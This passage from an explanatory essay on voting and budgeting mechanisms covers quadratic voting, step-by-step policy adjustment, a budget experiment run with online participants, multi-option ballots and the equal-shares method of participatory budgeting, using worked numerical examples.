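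The new methods looked less reliable when simulated voters behaved exactly as the survey respondents had. In *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, a revised version of the study, Casella and Sanchez report that 28% of minority wins in these simulations lowered welfare with storable votes, and 36% did with quadratic voting. Some respondents used their votes badly. In the quadratic group, for example, 40% chose the single heavy vote, although only 24% should have, given how much they said they cared about each proposal.

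A state that already holds several referendums on one day could easily add a bonus vote. Voters could then trade influence over growth policies for influence over local powers, if both were on the ballot. Voters in a country that holds a referendum on a single question, as Britain did in 2016, would have nothing to trade.

### Adjusting policy in small steps

*Aggregating Local Preferences to Guide Marginal Policy Adjustments* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2013) proposes a rule for making small changes to policies that are matters of degree, such as how many homes to build. Each person reports the direction they most want policy to move from where it is now. The government adds these directions together as arrows of equal length and moves policy a short way in the resulting direction.

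Suppose the three groups of voters want to change house building and local powers as follows:

| Group | Share of voters | Building | Local powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth-first | 40% | +0.8 | −0.6 |
| Local-first | 35% | 0 | +1 |
| Stability-first | 25% | −1 | 0 |
| **Weighted total** | | **+0.07** | **+0.11** |

Policy moves towards slightly more building and slightly more local power, although no group asked for both.

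A growth-first voter might pretend not to care about local powers in order to get more building. Her arrow would then be +1 on building and 0 on local powers. She would move policy further on building but no longer push against local powers, and overall her answer would be worth only 0.8 times as much to her as an honest one. She might still gain a little from a smaller lie, because what she wants changes slightly as policy moves. Benjamin and colleagues show that any such gain is second order, so halving the step cuts the gain to about a quarter.

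The arrows show how each voter trades one policy against another, but they are all the same length, so they don't show how much one voter cares compared with another. With only one issue, each voter can only say "more" or "less", and policy moves towards the median voter's ideal. With several issues, the result also depends on the choice of units, such as how many homes count as the same distance as one point of local power. As with other arithmetic means of voters' weights, a minority that wants exactly the opposite of the majority loses at every step.

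Policy stops moving when the arrows cancel out. This condition is much easier to meet than Plott's condition for a stable majority decision, since three equal groups pulling in directions 120° apart cancel out even though no two pull in opposite directions. Garg, Kamble and colleagues (2018), in *Iterative Local Voting for Collective Decision-making in Continuous Spaces*, explain that such a point exists under mild assumptions, and that no other policy would be better for everyone. A series of small steps has been proven to always reach it only in special cases.

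### An experiment with the US federal budget

Garg and colleagues tested this rule and two alternatives on over 2,000 online workers in the United States. Participants moved sliders to change spending on defence, on healthcare, and on transport, science and education, as well as income tax revenue. They could see how their choices affected the deficit. After every ten people, the researchers moved the budget to the average of their answers, and they gradually reduced how far anyone could move it. They compared three limits:

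- a separate limit on the change to each item
- a limit on the sum of the squared changes, which is the equal-length rule
- a limit on the sum of the changes

Three groups of about 200 people tested each limit, and each group worked from two different starting budgets. With a separate limit on each item, all six runs quickly reached the same budget. That budget almost exactly matched the median of what a different group said they wanted, except on healthcare. Under the equal-length rule, the three groups settled on two different budgets. With a limit on total changes, even two runs by the same people sometimes ended at different budgets.

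The separate limits look most practical, because a method that produces different results for similar groups of people is hard to defend. But they also record the least about people's priorities. A participant can't give up influence over defence to gain influence over healthcare, so using separate limits is close to voting issue by issue. As with Shepsle's structure-induced equilibrium, a majority might still prefer a proposal that changes two items at once.

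Misreporting is also harder to rule out over many steps. Garg and colleagues show that honesty is the best strategy for the last voter if the budget has no overall limits, but earlier voters may gain by anticipating later ones. Groups could also trade support across items. The experiment concerned a national decision but had no effect on the actual budget.

### Ballots with more than two options

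A ballot with several options can reveal a compromise that a yes-or-no vote would miss. But different ways of counting can produce different winners from the same voters, as the three-group example shows:

| Ballot | Result | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| One vote each | X 40, Y 35, Z 25 | X |
| Ranking, with the last-placed option eliminated | X 65, Y 35 | X |
| Approving two options each | X 65, Y 75, Z 60 | Y |
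| Borda points | X 105, Y 110, Z 85 | Y |
| Average score out of 10 | X 5.14, Y 5.28, Z 4.58 | Y |

Only the scores record how strongly people feel, and voters can exaggerate them without giving anything up. If growth-first voters give X a 10 and the other options 0, the average score for X rises to 6.02 and the average for Y falls to 3.28. Quadratic voting discourages this because each extra vote for the same option uses up more of a voter's credits than the one before.

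Countries have used ballots with several options for national decisions. In 2015 New Zealanders ranked five designs for a new flag, and in 2016 they chose between the winning design and the existing flag, which got about 57% of the vote. The second vote protected people who wanted no change, because the flag would change only if a majority preferred the new design.

Voting issue by issue avoids Ostrogorski's paradox, but people who want one policy only if another passes need to vote on combinations. Three yes-or-no issues have eight combinations, which could fit on a ballot, but ten issues have 1,024, so someone would have to choose a shortlist. A shortlist of Brexit options without a deal like Norway's would probably have left out the Condorcet winner.

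### Proportional budgeting in cities

More than 1,500 municipalities have let residents decide how to spend part of the public budget, according to *Participatory Budgeting* (Aziz and Shah, 2020). Paris and Madrid have each spent at least $100 million a year this way. Many cities fund the projects with the most votes until the money runs out, which can leave a large minority with nothing.

In Aziz and Shah's example, 3,000 residents have $7 million to spend. Projects A and B cost $3 million each, and the same 2,000 people support both. Projects C and D cost $2 million each, and each has 500 supporters of its own. Funding the most popular projects means building A and B, so 1,000 people get nothing. Funding A, C and D instead would give everyone something they want.

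The computer scientists Dominik Peters, Grzegorz Pierczyński and Piotr Skowron developed a proportional alternative, the method of equal shares. It gives each resident an equal part of the budget, here about $2,333, and funds a project only if its supporters can pay for it from their shares. The supporters of A would pay $1,500 each and then couldn't afford B. The supporters of C and D couldn't afford their projects either, so the city would need another rule for spending the remaining $4 million. If C and D cost $1 million each, their supporters could pay for both. Wieliczka in Poland and Aarau in Switzerland used this method in 2023.

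Equal shares ensures that large enough groups get some of what they want, without requiring information about how much they want it. It can balance a project that brings jobs against one that a neighbourhood prefers. Stability is harder to include, because these ballots usually offer only things to build. Much of the research assumes that funding another project never makes anyone worse off, an assumption Aziz and Shah call questionable. The method also requires something that can be divided between groups, such as part of a national budget, so a country couldn't use it to decide whether to leave the EU.
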